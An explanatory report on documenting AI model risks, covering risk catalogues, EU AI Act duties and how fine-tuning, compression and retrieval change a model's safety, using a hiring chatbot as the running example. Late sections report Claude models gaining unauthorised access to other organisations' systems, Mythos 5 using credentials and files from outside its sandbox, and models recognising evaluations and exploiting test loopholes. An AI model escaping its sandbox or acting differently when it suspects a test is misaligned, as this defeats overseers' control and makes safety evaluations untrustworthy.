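Mamirov and colleagues rated some companies much more favourably. They listed what documentation should contain, based on an earlier edition of the transparency index and on Annex IV of the EU AI Act. A program searched public documents about 50 models, and three language models voted on whether each item was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The whole exercise cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while smaller providers scored between 40% and 65%.

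xAI's 80% is hard to square with the 14 points out of 100 that it received from Wan and colleagues. Part of the explanation is that the two studies asked about different things. The transparency index covers subjects such as training data, energy use and who uses the model, while Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of their points to safety tests and severe risks. The index also assessed Grok 3, whereas Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for the later Grok 4.1. A company can therefore look open or secretive depending on the list.

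Neither score would help the hiring firm much. Mamirov and colleagues gave tests of fairness and bias 3 points out of 100, so a model could score 97% without them. Annex IV also sets out the documentation for high-risk systems rather than for models, so a high score doesn't show that a model's developer has met its own legal duties.

The findings about individual subjects are more useful. Each model could earn up to 4 points for documentation of hallucinations (made-up answers), and the 50 models together lost 124 of the possible 200 points. For documentation of deceptive behaviour, they lost 148 of 200.

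Even when two companies have tested for bias, their results may not be comparable. Mamirov and colleagues found information about how to use a model under 97 different headings. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the most advanced models rarely come with results from standard tests of responsible AI, and the standardised data needed to track fairness over time doesn't exist. The hiring firm could read two long reports in full and still not know which model treats dialect writers better.

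Documentation is also thin for finished products. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision) and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Products that automate business work had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety information missing. The hiring firm might find even less documentation if it bought a screening agent instead of building its own chatbot.

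### What a missing entry means

If the hiring firm searches a catalogue for its model and finds nothing about dialect, the model may have no such weakness. It is also possible that nobody tested for it, that the developer found the weakness but did not report it, or that the warning is on the parent model's card. The catalogue by Rao and colleagues may also lack the information because the model is newer than July 2024.

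The firm learns little from the absence of a warning. If half of all models handled dialect badly, and developers reported the problem for 2% of those models, then 49.5% of the models without a warning would still handle dialect badly, compared with 50% of all models.

For popular models, a missing warning might be slightly stronger evidence that a model doesn't have the weakness. If developers reported the weakness in 39% of cases, the share of the 100 most downloaded models that had a limitations section in 2022, then 38% of the models without a warning would still have it. That assumption is generous, because many limitations sections contain little except disclaimers. By contrast, if a test failed nine out of ten models with the weakness and passed every model without it, only about 9% of the models that passed would have the weakness.

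The number of entries is an equally poor guide to which model is safer. Developers who evaluate their models are more likely to document risks, so a carefully tested model may have a longer list than an untested one. A firm that chose the model with the shortest list would often reward a developer for not documenting risks. Compliance software that turned the number of entries into a risk score would also give developers a reason to write less.

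Staufer and colleagues use three labels to make gaps easier to interpret. They write "None found" when they found no public information, "None" when they confirmed that something is absent, and "Not applicable" when the question doesn't apply to a product. A risk catalogue could adapt these labels, as the table shows for dialect.

| Entry in the catalogue | What it would mean | What the hiring firm could do |
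|---|---|---|
| Weakness found | A test or a developer's warning identified the problem | Measure its effect on applicants' scores |
| Tested, none found | A named test of a named version did not detect the problem | Check that the test used similar text, then run a smaller trial |
| No information found | Someone searched for evidence and found none | Ask the provider, and test the model |
| Not applicable | The model doesn't process language | Look for other risks |

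Checking hundreds of thousands of models for each of the catalogue's 2,863 risks would be impossible, but a smaller project is realistic. Seven researchers filled in the 1,350 entries of the agent index, and a similar effort could cover 30 risks for each of 45 popular models. For hiring, dialect bias would be a sensible risk to include.

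## Which laws ask for information about a model's risks?

The EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, mainly through a technical description. Developers of high-risk systems must analyse the risks of those systems, and makers of the most capable models must assess certain large-scale risks, but the Act does not require any developer to publish a list of a model's weaknesses.

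Under the EU AI Act, information should pass from the model's provider to the system's builder and then to the deployer, who uses the system. *Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it for the authorities and for companies that want to build on it. A company that builds a high-risk system must manage its risks under *Article 9* and write technical documentation under *Article 11*. *Article 13* requires the company to give deployers instructions that describe the system's limitations. *Article 25* covers suppliers' obligations to a company that uses their products in a high-risk system.

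| Provision | Who owes it, and to whom | What it concerns | What a risk record could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | The provider of a general-purpose model, to the authorities on request | The model | Test results |
| Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | The provider of a general-purpose model, to companies that plan to build on it | The model | Limitations that affect the planned system |
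| Article 55(1) | The provider of one of the most capable general-purpose models, which must be able to show the Commission its work | The model | Large-scale risks to investigate |
| Article 25(2) | The original provider of a system, to a company that becomes its new provider | The system | Known limitations and failure modes |
| Article 25(4) | A supplier and the provider of a high-risk system, to each other | The model or another component | Subjects for their written agreement |
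| Article 9 | The provider of a high-risk system, which must be able to show the authorities its work | The system in its intended use | Risks to investigate |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider of a high-risk system, to authorities and certification bodies | The system in its intended use | Evidence about the model inside it |
| Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system, to deployers | The system in its intended use | Possible warnings, once the provider has tested the system |

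### What the maker of a general-purpose model has to disclose

Article 53 covers only general-purpose models, so it doesn't apply to a small model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. As a rough test, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

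The provider of such a model has to keep technical documentation for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Article 53, this documentation includes the results of the model's evaluation. However, Annex XI, which sets out the minimum contents, requires most providers to include only information such as the model's architecture, training data and energy use. It lists evaluation results, methods for finding limitations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) only for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Article 55 also requires the providers of those models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks from a model's most advanced capabilities that could have large-scale effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society.

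The rules on what companies building on the model must receive contain a similar mismatch. Article 53 requires documentation that gives them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. But the minimum contents in Annex XII cover matters such as the licence, the intended tasks and the maximum size of inputs, and include no limitations, risks or test results. A provider could supply every item on the list and leave out a dialect weakness that it had measured. It might then be in breach of the broader requirement, but the hiring firm would struggle to complain because it would not know about the weakness.

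The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, turns the annexes into a *Model Documentation Form*. The form has no field for limitations, risks or test results either. The closest field is for a description, ideally about 200 words long, of any methods the provider used to deal with bias in the training data. Only the authorities can ask for this description, and they couldn't learn from it how the finished model treats dialect. The hiring firm would receive a description of the model's intended or prohibited uses, which might show that the provider had ruled out recruitment.

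The form could still help people look up risks. It has fields for a unique model name and the versions covered. Under "Model dependencies", a provider that made its model by modifying another general-purpose model has to name the original and its version, so the hiring firm could trace a derived model to its parent and find the parent's warnings. A short model card may not give enough information to do this. But only the authorities get the form's evidence that a model is authentic, such as a code calculated from its files, so the firm may find it harder to confirm that its copy is the documented version.

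Providers that follow the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) also promise to give companies building on their models, on request, any further information they need to understand the relevant limitations or comply with the Act. Providers must supply it within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, but can still protect their trade secrets.

Risk records could be especially useful here, because the firm has to know what to ask. A question about "any limitations" will probably get a general disclaimer. If the firm has found a record of a test that showed dialect prejudice in an earlier version of the model, it can ask whether the provider repeated the test on the current version and what the result was.

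The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta are not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with Article 53, but they have to show this another way and have not promised to reply within 14 days.

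The documentation also doesn't have to be public. ODI's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* criticises the Code because signatories need to share the documentation only with the AI Office and companies building on the model. The Code encourages them to consider publishing it but doesn't require it. Rao and colleagues built their catalogue from public model cards, so the same method would miss anything providers disclosed only in private.

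### What the provider of a high-risk system has to do

If the hiring firm builds its own screening chatbot, Article 9 makes the firm responsible for managing the chatbot's risks for as long as it is in use. The firm has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when the chatbot is used as intended. It also has to estimate the risks from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The duty covers only risks that the firm can reasonably reduce through the chatbot's design or by giving people adequate technical information.

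A record of dialect prejudice in the model would help with the first step. Article 9 doesn't specify who must know about a risk for it to count as "known", but the firm would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a published weakness in the exact model it was using.

Even with the record, the firm has to do its own testing. Article 9 requires the provider to set measures and thresholds, then test the system against them before it goes into use. The firm could write the same cover letters in standard English and in dialect, and decide in advance how large an average difference in scores it would accept. If the difference were larger, the firm might tell the chatbot to ignore writing style, then repeat the test.

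*Annex IV* sets out what the technical documentation must contain. The model's record would fit most directly into the account of how the firm used or modified components from other companies. The documentation also has to include:

- signed and dated test reports, with the measures used for potentially discriminatory effects;
- the system's accuracy for specific groups of people;
- foreseeable sources of discrimination, given the system's purpose.

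For these, the firm needs results from the chatbot itself, though it can use a test of the model to explain why it looked for dialect bias.

Some of the information listed in Annex IV is hard for the firm to obtain. Where relevant, the documentation should describe the scope of the training data and how the developer obtained it. The Model Documentation Form provides these details to the authorities but not to companies building on the model, which receive only the type of data, its general origin and how the provider processed it. The firm would have to request the rest. The Act lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form, which the Commission has to produce.

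If the firm buys a finished screening tool instead, these duties fall on the vendor, and the firm receives instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the tool's limitations and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could threaten fundamental rights. They must also give the tool's performance for specific groups "when appropriate", which leaves the vendor some discretion. A vendor that knew about the dialect problem should therefore warn the firm, and some public bodies could use that warning in a fundamental rights impact assessment.

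These instructions could become a new public source of information about risks. Annex VIII of the Act requires providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring systems, to put the instructions in an EU database that is largely open to the public. A catalogue could collect the warnings in these instructions but would have to label them as warnings about systems. To link a warning to a model, the catalogue's makers would also need to know which model the system contained.

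### The exemptions for openly licensed models

Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from both documentation duties if the licence lets people use, modify and share the model, and the developer publishes the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Developers of exempt models still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, but neither is about how the model behaves.

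Many of the models on Hugging Face that fall under Article 53 probably qualify for this exemption, if their licences are open enough. Article 53 gives the firm no right to documentation of the exempt models' limitations. If the developer wrote a warning, a public catalogue may be the easiest place for the firm to find it.

Article 25(4) contains a narrower exemption. The article requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model or other component, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

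If the firm builds its screening chatbot on an open general-purpose model, Article 53 may not require the developer to give the firm any documentation, but Article 25(4) still appears to require a written agreement between them on the information the firm needs. Article 25(4) doesn't specify how they would make this agreement when the firm downloads the model for free and has never spoken to the developer. The licence might count as a written agreement, but a licence that offers the model "as is" would specify very little.

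For an open model that isn't general-purpose, the firm probably has no right to information under either provision. Recital 89 of the Act says that developers of such models should be encouraged to use model cards, but they aren't required to.

### When someone modifies a model or system

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new version, with its own duties under Article 53. As a rough rule, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the company as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 calculations for most models and a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk.

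The hiring firm would be very unlikely to reach this threshold. Suppose its model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the firm trains it further on 10,000 old application letters of about 500 tokens each. For a given model size, the computing power used in training grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so the firm would need about five trillion tokens, a million times the roughly five million in its letters.

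The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the modification changes the model's risks. If the old letters came with the firm's past hiring decisions, even brief training on them could teach the model to prefer people like those the firm had already hired. The firm would not have to produce new model documentation under Article 53. But once the high-risk rules apply, Article 9 would require it to look for this problem, because it would be the provider of a high-risk system.

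Even above the threshold, the Code limits the new provider's documentation to the modification. A reader would need the original model's documentation for everything else. If the original has an open licence and qualifies for the exemption, its developer may never have had to write that documentation.

Separate rules, which don't depend on computing power, determine when a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 25(1), this happens if the company puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The hiring firm would meet the last condition if it bought an ordinary office chatbot and began using it to score job applicants.

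Under the July amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the chatbot's original provider would then have to give the firm sufficient technical documentation and targeted access for testing, and inform it about "known limitations and failure modes". That phrase is closer to describing a risk record than anything in Annexes XI and XII. The amendment also lets authorities impose fines for breaches of Article 25(2) and (4).

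But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough. The hiring firm would then be responsible for the system, but the provider wouldn't have to tell the firm about known faults. The firm would at least have a warning before it bought the chatbot.

### When the duties apply

Some of these duties already apply, but most of those concerning the hiring firm's own system begin in December 2027. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the July amendment, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the Act's closing articles.

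| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties begins |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have to comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
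| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply |

In December 2026, the hiring firm can therefore ask the provider of a recent general-purpose model for the documentation that Article 53 requires, unless the model is exempt. It can't yet rely on Article 25, which is part of the high-risk rules. Every model in the catalogue by Rao and colleagues was online by July 2024, so providers of any that fall under Article 53 and were on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

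The high-risk rules also treat older systems more leniently. If a vendor puts a screening tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the vendor can keep selling the same tool to new customers. Replacing the language model inside it might count as a significant change, but the amendment doesn't say so. If the design stayed the same, the rules wouldn't apply to a city council's use of an older screening tool until August 2030.

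### Guidelines and standards

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules partly because technical standards and official guidance were late. The most important of these are harmonised standards, European standards that a company can follow to be presumed compliant. Without them, the hiring firm has to decide for itself what counts as an adequate search for risks and document in detail how it met each requirement.

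The original Act also set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The examples in these guidelines matter most in borderline cases. Using a chatbot to score job applicants is clearly high-risk, but a tool that only copies employment dates from CVs might qualify for an exception if it poses no significant risk. Its provider would have to document that judgement. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on Article 25, and these could clarify what a written agreement means for a free download.

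In the meantime, companies can use international standards. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 23894, which offers techniques for identifying and treating AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI. The firm can list both in its technical documentation, but neither carries the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about the firm's procedures but wouldn't show that the chatbot treats dialect fairly.

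The closest thing to a risk checklist in their overview is the Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide from NIST, the US standards agency. It covers made-up answers, harmful content, privacy, cybersecurity and intellectual property, among other subjects. The firm could search a model-level catalogue for entries on each subject. Where it found none, it would need to test the model or ask the provider.

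### Rules outside the EU

China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI apply to services rather than to models in general. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, Article 17 requires a security evaluation and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A record of a model's known faults could help a company prepare the evaluation. The rule probably wouldn't cover the hiring firm's private screening tool, but it might cover a public chatbot built on the same model.

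Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal bodies since 2019 and requires an impact assessment before they automate decisions about people. It places no duties on private employers. Irigoyen and colleagues still listed the Canadian and Chinese rules as binding in 2026. Their overview also includes M-24-10, a US government memorandum that the White House had replaced in April 2025, so it isn't a perfect guide to current law.

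## Why are a model's risks different from those of the system built on it?

A model's tendency to make a particular mistake is only one part of a deployed system's risk. The rest depends on who encounters the mistake, how badly it could hurt them, and whether anything catches it first. The system's developers can also change how the model behaves, for example by training it further or giving it documents to use.

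### The four parts of a deployed system's risk

The same heatwave can kill far more people in one city than in another. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, therefore divides risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work to apply this division to AI.

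A hazard is a possible source of harm, and exposure is whatever the hazard might affect. Vulnerability means the circumstances that make people more susceptible to harm, and responses are existing measures that counteract it. Hazards make harm more likely and good responses make it less likely. The severity of the harm depends on how strong the hazard is, what is exposed to it and how vulnerable people are.

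The table applies the four parts to a model that handles second-language writing badly, first in the hiring firm's chatbot and then in a spelling tool.

| Part of the risk | Screening chatbot | Spelling tool | Who can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model underrates letters by second-language writers | The model "corrects" phrases that were already right | The model's developer, or anyone who tests the model |
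| Exposure | Qualified applicants who write in a second language | People who write with the tool | The organisation that uses the system |
| Vulnerability | Some applicants have no other job offers | A bad suggestion costs most writers a few seconds | The organisation, if it asks the people affected |
| Response | A recruiter reviews the rejections | The writer can ignore a suggestion | The organisation that uses the system |

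A model-level catalogue can help with the first row, but it can't fill in the others. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about tests of advanced models' abilities. It treats these abilities as sources of risk, so a test score is an input to a risk estimate and can't replace the estimate.

Ferrigno and colleagues also criticise the EU AI Act for classifying systems by their intended use, which they argue can make the rules too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. For example, two hiring tools fall into the same legal category even if recruiters catch most mistakes at one firm and nobody checks for them at the other.

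### An invented example

Suppose the model in the firm's chatbot wrongly rejects 12% of qualified applicants who write in a second language and 5% of other qualified applicants. (All figures here are invented.) Of 10,000 qualified applicants, 800 write in a second language, and the chatbot wrongly rejects 96 of them. At the 5% rate, it would wrongly reject 40, so the gap causes 56 extra wrongful rejections.

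The model stays the same in every row of the next table.

| Situation | Extra wrongful rejections |
|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the chatbot's decisions | 56 |
| Recruiters catch half of all wrongful rejections | 28 |
| Recruiters catch half of the mistakes about other applicants, but only a quarter of those about second-language writers | 52 |
| Only 80 of the 10,000 applicants write in a second language, with no review | About 6 |
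| 3,000 of the 10,000 write in a second language, with no review | 210 |
| The firm uses the model only in a spelling tool | 0 |

The third row shows how human review can fail unnoticed. If recruiters share some of the model's bias, review still cuts the total number of wrongful rejections from 556 to 302, but it helps second-language writers very little. The firm would see this only if it counted the mistakes for each group separately.

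Even the 12% depends partly on the firm, which chose the instructions and the pass mark. With a lower pass mark, the chatbot would wrongly reject fewer people in both groups. A catalogue could record that the model gives second-language letters lower scores, but not how many people a particular firm would turn away.

### Fine-tuning and compression

Fine-tuning, in which a firm trains a model further on its own data, can change the hazard itself. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, analysed 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. Ordinary fine-tuning, with no harmful intent, caused large changes in safety. These were often contradictory, with a model improving on one safety test and getting worse on another.

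Two models with the same parent can also differ greatly in safety. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared two medical versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. On the paper's measure of unsafe responses, the parent scored 1.6 and the medical versions scored 4.8 and 61.2. A catalogue that copied the parent's score to both versions would be roughly right about the first but would greatly understate how unsafe the second is.

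Training a model on even a small amount of new data can make it less safe. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* trained models on 5,000 pairs of real messages from a booking helpdesk. Before this training, the models firmly refused an average of 42.6% of harmful requests, and afterwards they refused less than 10%. When the training messages contained personal information, some of the harmful answers leaked it. This matters for the hiring firm because old application letters are full of personal information. Training on 10,000 of them would still leave the firm far below the threshold at which it becomes the model's provider under EU guidelines.

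Language also affects how fine-tuning changes a model's safety. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports on three families of models fine-tuned on harmless data in nine languages. In some settings, the models became four times as likely to comply with harmful requests, and the result depended on both the training language and the test language. If the firm fine-tuned its model on letters written in German, it would learn little about the new model's safety from an English test of the original.

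Most of this evidence concerns requests that a model should refuse, which is a different task from scoring job applicants. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) is more relevant because it found that fine-tuning a model for coding increased stereotype bias, though in another setting fine-tuning improved the model's behaviour. So the firm can't assume either that training on an unrelated task leaves bias unchanged or that it makes bias worse.

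Some of the variation could come from the tests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the choice of safety test and of the program that judges the answers. Fine-tuned models sometimes respond with incoherent text, which automated judges can't rate reliably. These problems cast more doubt on the exact size of the effects than on their existence, since 15 of 16 fine-tuned models in *SafeTune* (2026) scored below their reference model on refusals.

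*SafeTune* recommends measuring the change in every deployed version. A catalogue's makers could hardly do this, since *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models on Hugging Face derived from four small originals. The organisation that fine-tunes a model is better placed to repeat the tests that matter for its use.

Compressing a model can also change its behaviour. The usual method, quantization, stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three models on 12,148 questions about people. The questions never gave enough information to answer, so the right response was always "unknown".

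One test of compression used only questions that each full-size model had answered five times without choosing the stereotype. After compression from 16 bits to 3, Qwen2.5-7B gave stereotyped answers to 6% of these questions, Mistral-7B to 18% and Phi-3.5-mini to 21%. At 8 bits, the figure was below 1% for all three. Answers vary slightly between runs, but the low figure at 8 bits suggests that this variation explains little of the rise at 3 bits.

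*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that compression increased stereotyping and unfairness but made the models' output less toxic. The original model's record could therefore understate a heavily compressed version's risk of bias and overstate its risk of abusive language. The hiring firm should test the compressed file it plans to run, especially if it chose a 3-bit version to save on hardware.

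### Documents, tools and filters around the model

Many companies let a model look things up in their own documents before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. People often expect this to make a model safer, because it makes fewer things up. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions:

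- no documents;
- documents that included the answer;
- documents on the same topic, but without the answer;
- unrelated, harmless documents.

All five models gave the most unsafe responses when the documents they were given contained the answer, even though every document came from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6% of the harmful questions correctly without documents and 41% with documents that contained the answer. Unrelated documents made the models safer than they were with no documents. Testing the model alone could therefore overstate or understate the system's risk, depending on which documents the system retrieves.

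Experts disagree about how far harmless documents can make a model's answers unsafe. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, studied eleven models and found that a safe model with safe documents could still produce unsafe answers. In the later experiment by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, documents on the same topic clearly had this effect on only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The rate of unsafe answers from another model, Phi-4-14B, rose slightly but stayed very low.

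The hiring firm might let its chatbot look up notes on employees who did well. If nearly all of those employees wrote in standard English, the model could start treating that style as a sign of ability. Nobody has tested this case, and no catalogue could include it, because only the firm has the notes.

The tools a system gives a model affect how much harm the model's mistakes can cause. If a chatbot only suggests a score for a job applicant, a recruiter has time to disagree, but a chatbot that can also send emails might reject the applicant before anyone checks the score. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration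 mistake had connected the models to the internet.

The same model can pose very different risks depending on whether filters block certain requests or answers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic makes it available to all users. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos, which lacks those safeguards according to Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026). A record that the model "assists with cyberattacks" would need to name the product.

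Developers can also adjust the filters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic considers the safeguards as strong as before. If both are true, most of the requests that were no longer blocked were probably harmless. A firm that downloads an open model doesn't get any filters that the developer runs on its own website.

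### New versions and products with several models

Pogorelec reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox (a closed test environment) in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. A record that gave only the name "Mythos" would be seriously misleading about one of the two models.

Sometimes even a version number doesn't identify a model precisely enough. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its observations on Mythos 5.2 when the model came out on 9 November, but they dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. Outside evaluators often have to test early snapshots to finish before a release. A catalogue entry based on their results should therefore name the snapshot as well as the version.

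A model the hiring firm has downloaded stays the same until the firm replaces it. If the firm uses a model over the internet, the provider might replace the model without changing its name. The firm can protect itself by asking for a fixed version, if the provider offers one. It can also keep a set of sample letters, score them again every week and investigate if the scores shift.

Products that contain several models are even harder to assess. A tool for video interviews might use one model to transcribe what the applicant says and another to score the transcript. If, again with invented numbers, the transcription model garbles the answers of 10% of applicants with strong accents, and the scoring model rejects half of the qualified people whose answers are garbled, the tool rejects 5% of qualified applicants with strong accents because of transcription errors. The transcription model's record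 might mention accents but not rejections, and the scoring model's record might mention neither.

One component can also hide a fault in another. Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave the documents directly to the models because a poor search component might miss a harmful document and make the system seem safer than it is. In a real product, improving the search component could make the system more dangerous even though the language model hadn't changed.

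### Do test results predict behaviour in use?

Touzet and colleagues argue that a model's output in a laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about its behaviour elsewhere. For example, a published test may ask the model one short question about a tweet, while a hiring firm's chatbot assesses cover letters using two pages of scoring rules.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This doesn't prove that a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, but it makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous abilities could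 go undetected before release because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

Nobody has shown that this affects the scoring of job applications, but hundreds of nearly identical letters that differ only in dialect would look a lot like a test. The firm could mix these letters with ordinary applications and use the same instructions, documents and filters that the chatbot will have in use.

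The firm would also need about 250 letters from qualified people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the invented example, between 12% and 5%. With 20 letters in each group, it would expect two or three wrongful rejections in one and one in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. After launch, it would still need independent judgements of some real applications, including rejected ones.

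### Why is it hard to link an incident to a model?

News reports about AI often name only a product, such as a search engine, or a capability, such as face recognition. A rejected applicant may know only that a company used "AI". Even if a journalist finds out who sold the screening tool, the vendor might not disclose which model the tool used, and might have replaced that model since the rejection.

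Knowing which model was involved in an incident isn't enough to establish the cause. In the four security incidents, Anthropic knew which models were involved and had records of what they did. In its assessment, it still identified the models' behaviour, the misconfigured test environment and the absence of the safeguards that come with its released models as contributing factors. A catalogue that recorded only that Claude "gains access to other organisations' systems" would omit the conditions under which it happened.

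These incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. Outsiders who want to link an incident to a model rarely have any transcripts.

If a rejected applicant complains, the hiring firm can at least run experiments. It could score the same letter with a different model and the same instructions, then with the original model and neutral instructions. If only the change of model reverses the rejection, the model is the more likely cause. If only the new instructions reverse it, the firm should look at what it told the chatbot to reward. If either change alone reverses it, the model and the instructions probably caused the rejection together. The firm would need to have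 kept the letter, the instructions and the model version, and to repeat each run several times because the scores can vary.

Without such records, the safest course is to attach the incident to the product and list the model as a component whose role is unknown. RiskRAG's matching of incidents to models can suggest what to investigate, but a match doesn't show that the model caused the incident. Incident counts are also a poor way to compare models, since a model that millions of people use will probably have more incidents than an equally faulty one that hardly anyone uses.

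### Weaknesses that carry over

Some of a model's weaknesses appear in most of its uses and depend little on who the user is. A model that can't process Finnish will work poorly in any product that has to handle Finnish text. If a model can process only 128 tokens at a time, every system built on it has to split or truncate longer documents.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that a model's risks carry over to the system built on it. Of the five models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested, Phi-4-14B was the safest both with and without documents, and Llama-3.1-8B came second both times. This partly supports An and colleagues' conclusion that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. But Qwen-2.5-7B fell from third place to last when the documents contained the answer.

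In Rath and Maliakkal's compression experiment, the same Qwen model was the least biased of the three models at the start and developed the fewest new biases. A model can therefore keep its good behaviour through one kind of change and lose it through another, so a general label such as "robust" would be of little use in a catalogue.

Missing abilities probably carry over from a model to the systems built on it more reliably than learned habits do. Training on a few thousand helpdesk messages was enough to weaken models' habit of refusing harmful requests, and heavy compression weakened their habit of answering "unknown". A model that has seen almost no Finnish is unlikely to learn it from either change, though a developer could teach it deliberately. Dialect prejudice is harder to classify because it seems to involve both associations from the training data and habits that developers added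 later.

Recording a weakness once can save a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 firms build on the same model, and each would need three days to discover that it underrates second-language writers, for a total of 3,000 days. If one tester spends three days finding the weakness and publishes it, and each firm then spends half a day checking whether it applies, the total is 503 days. These figures are invented, and they assume that every firm would otherwise look for the problem. Many small firms wouldn't, so without the record, there might be nobody checking whether the weakness affects their applicants.

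## Can software check compliance from a model's records?

Software can check whether a company's records are complete, how well a model does on tests, and whether a document appears to describe a compliant system. It can't yet check whether the document is accurate. Developers have tried three main methods: applying fixed rules to structured records, running tests that stand in for legal requirements, and using a language model to read the documentation.

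### What a manual check costs

Cost is one of the main reasons to automate. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) cites an official estimate, which accompanied the draft EU AI Act, that reviewing the documents for an AI system that is a safety component of a product would take one to two and a half days and cost €3,000 to €7,500. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) reports much higher estimates for complying with the whole Act: up to €400,000 for some types of system, and up to 17% of a system's total cost.

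The lower figures cover only the time to read existing documents. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) presents the 17% as the share spent on the assessment alone, but this could be true only of small projects, since €7,500 is 17% of about €44,000.

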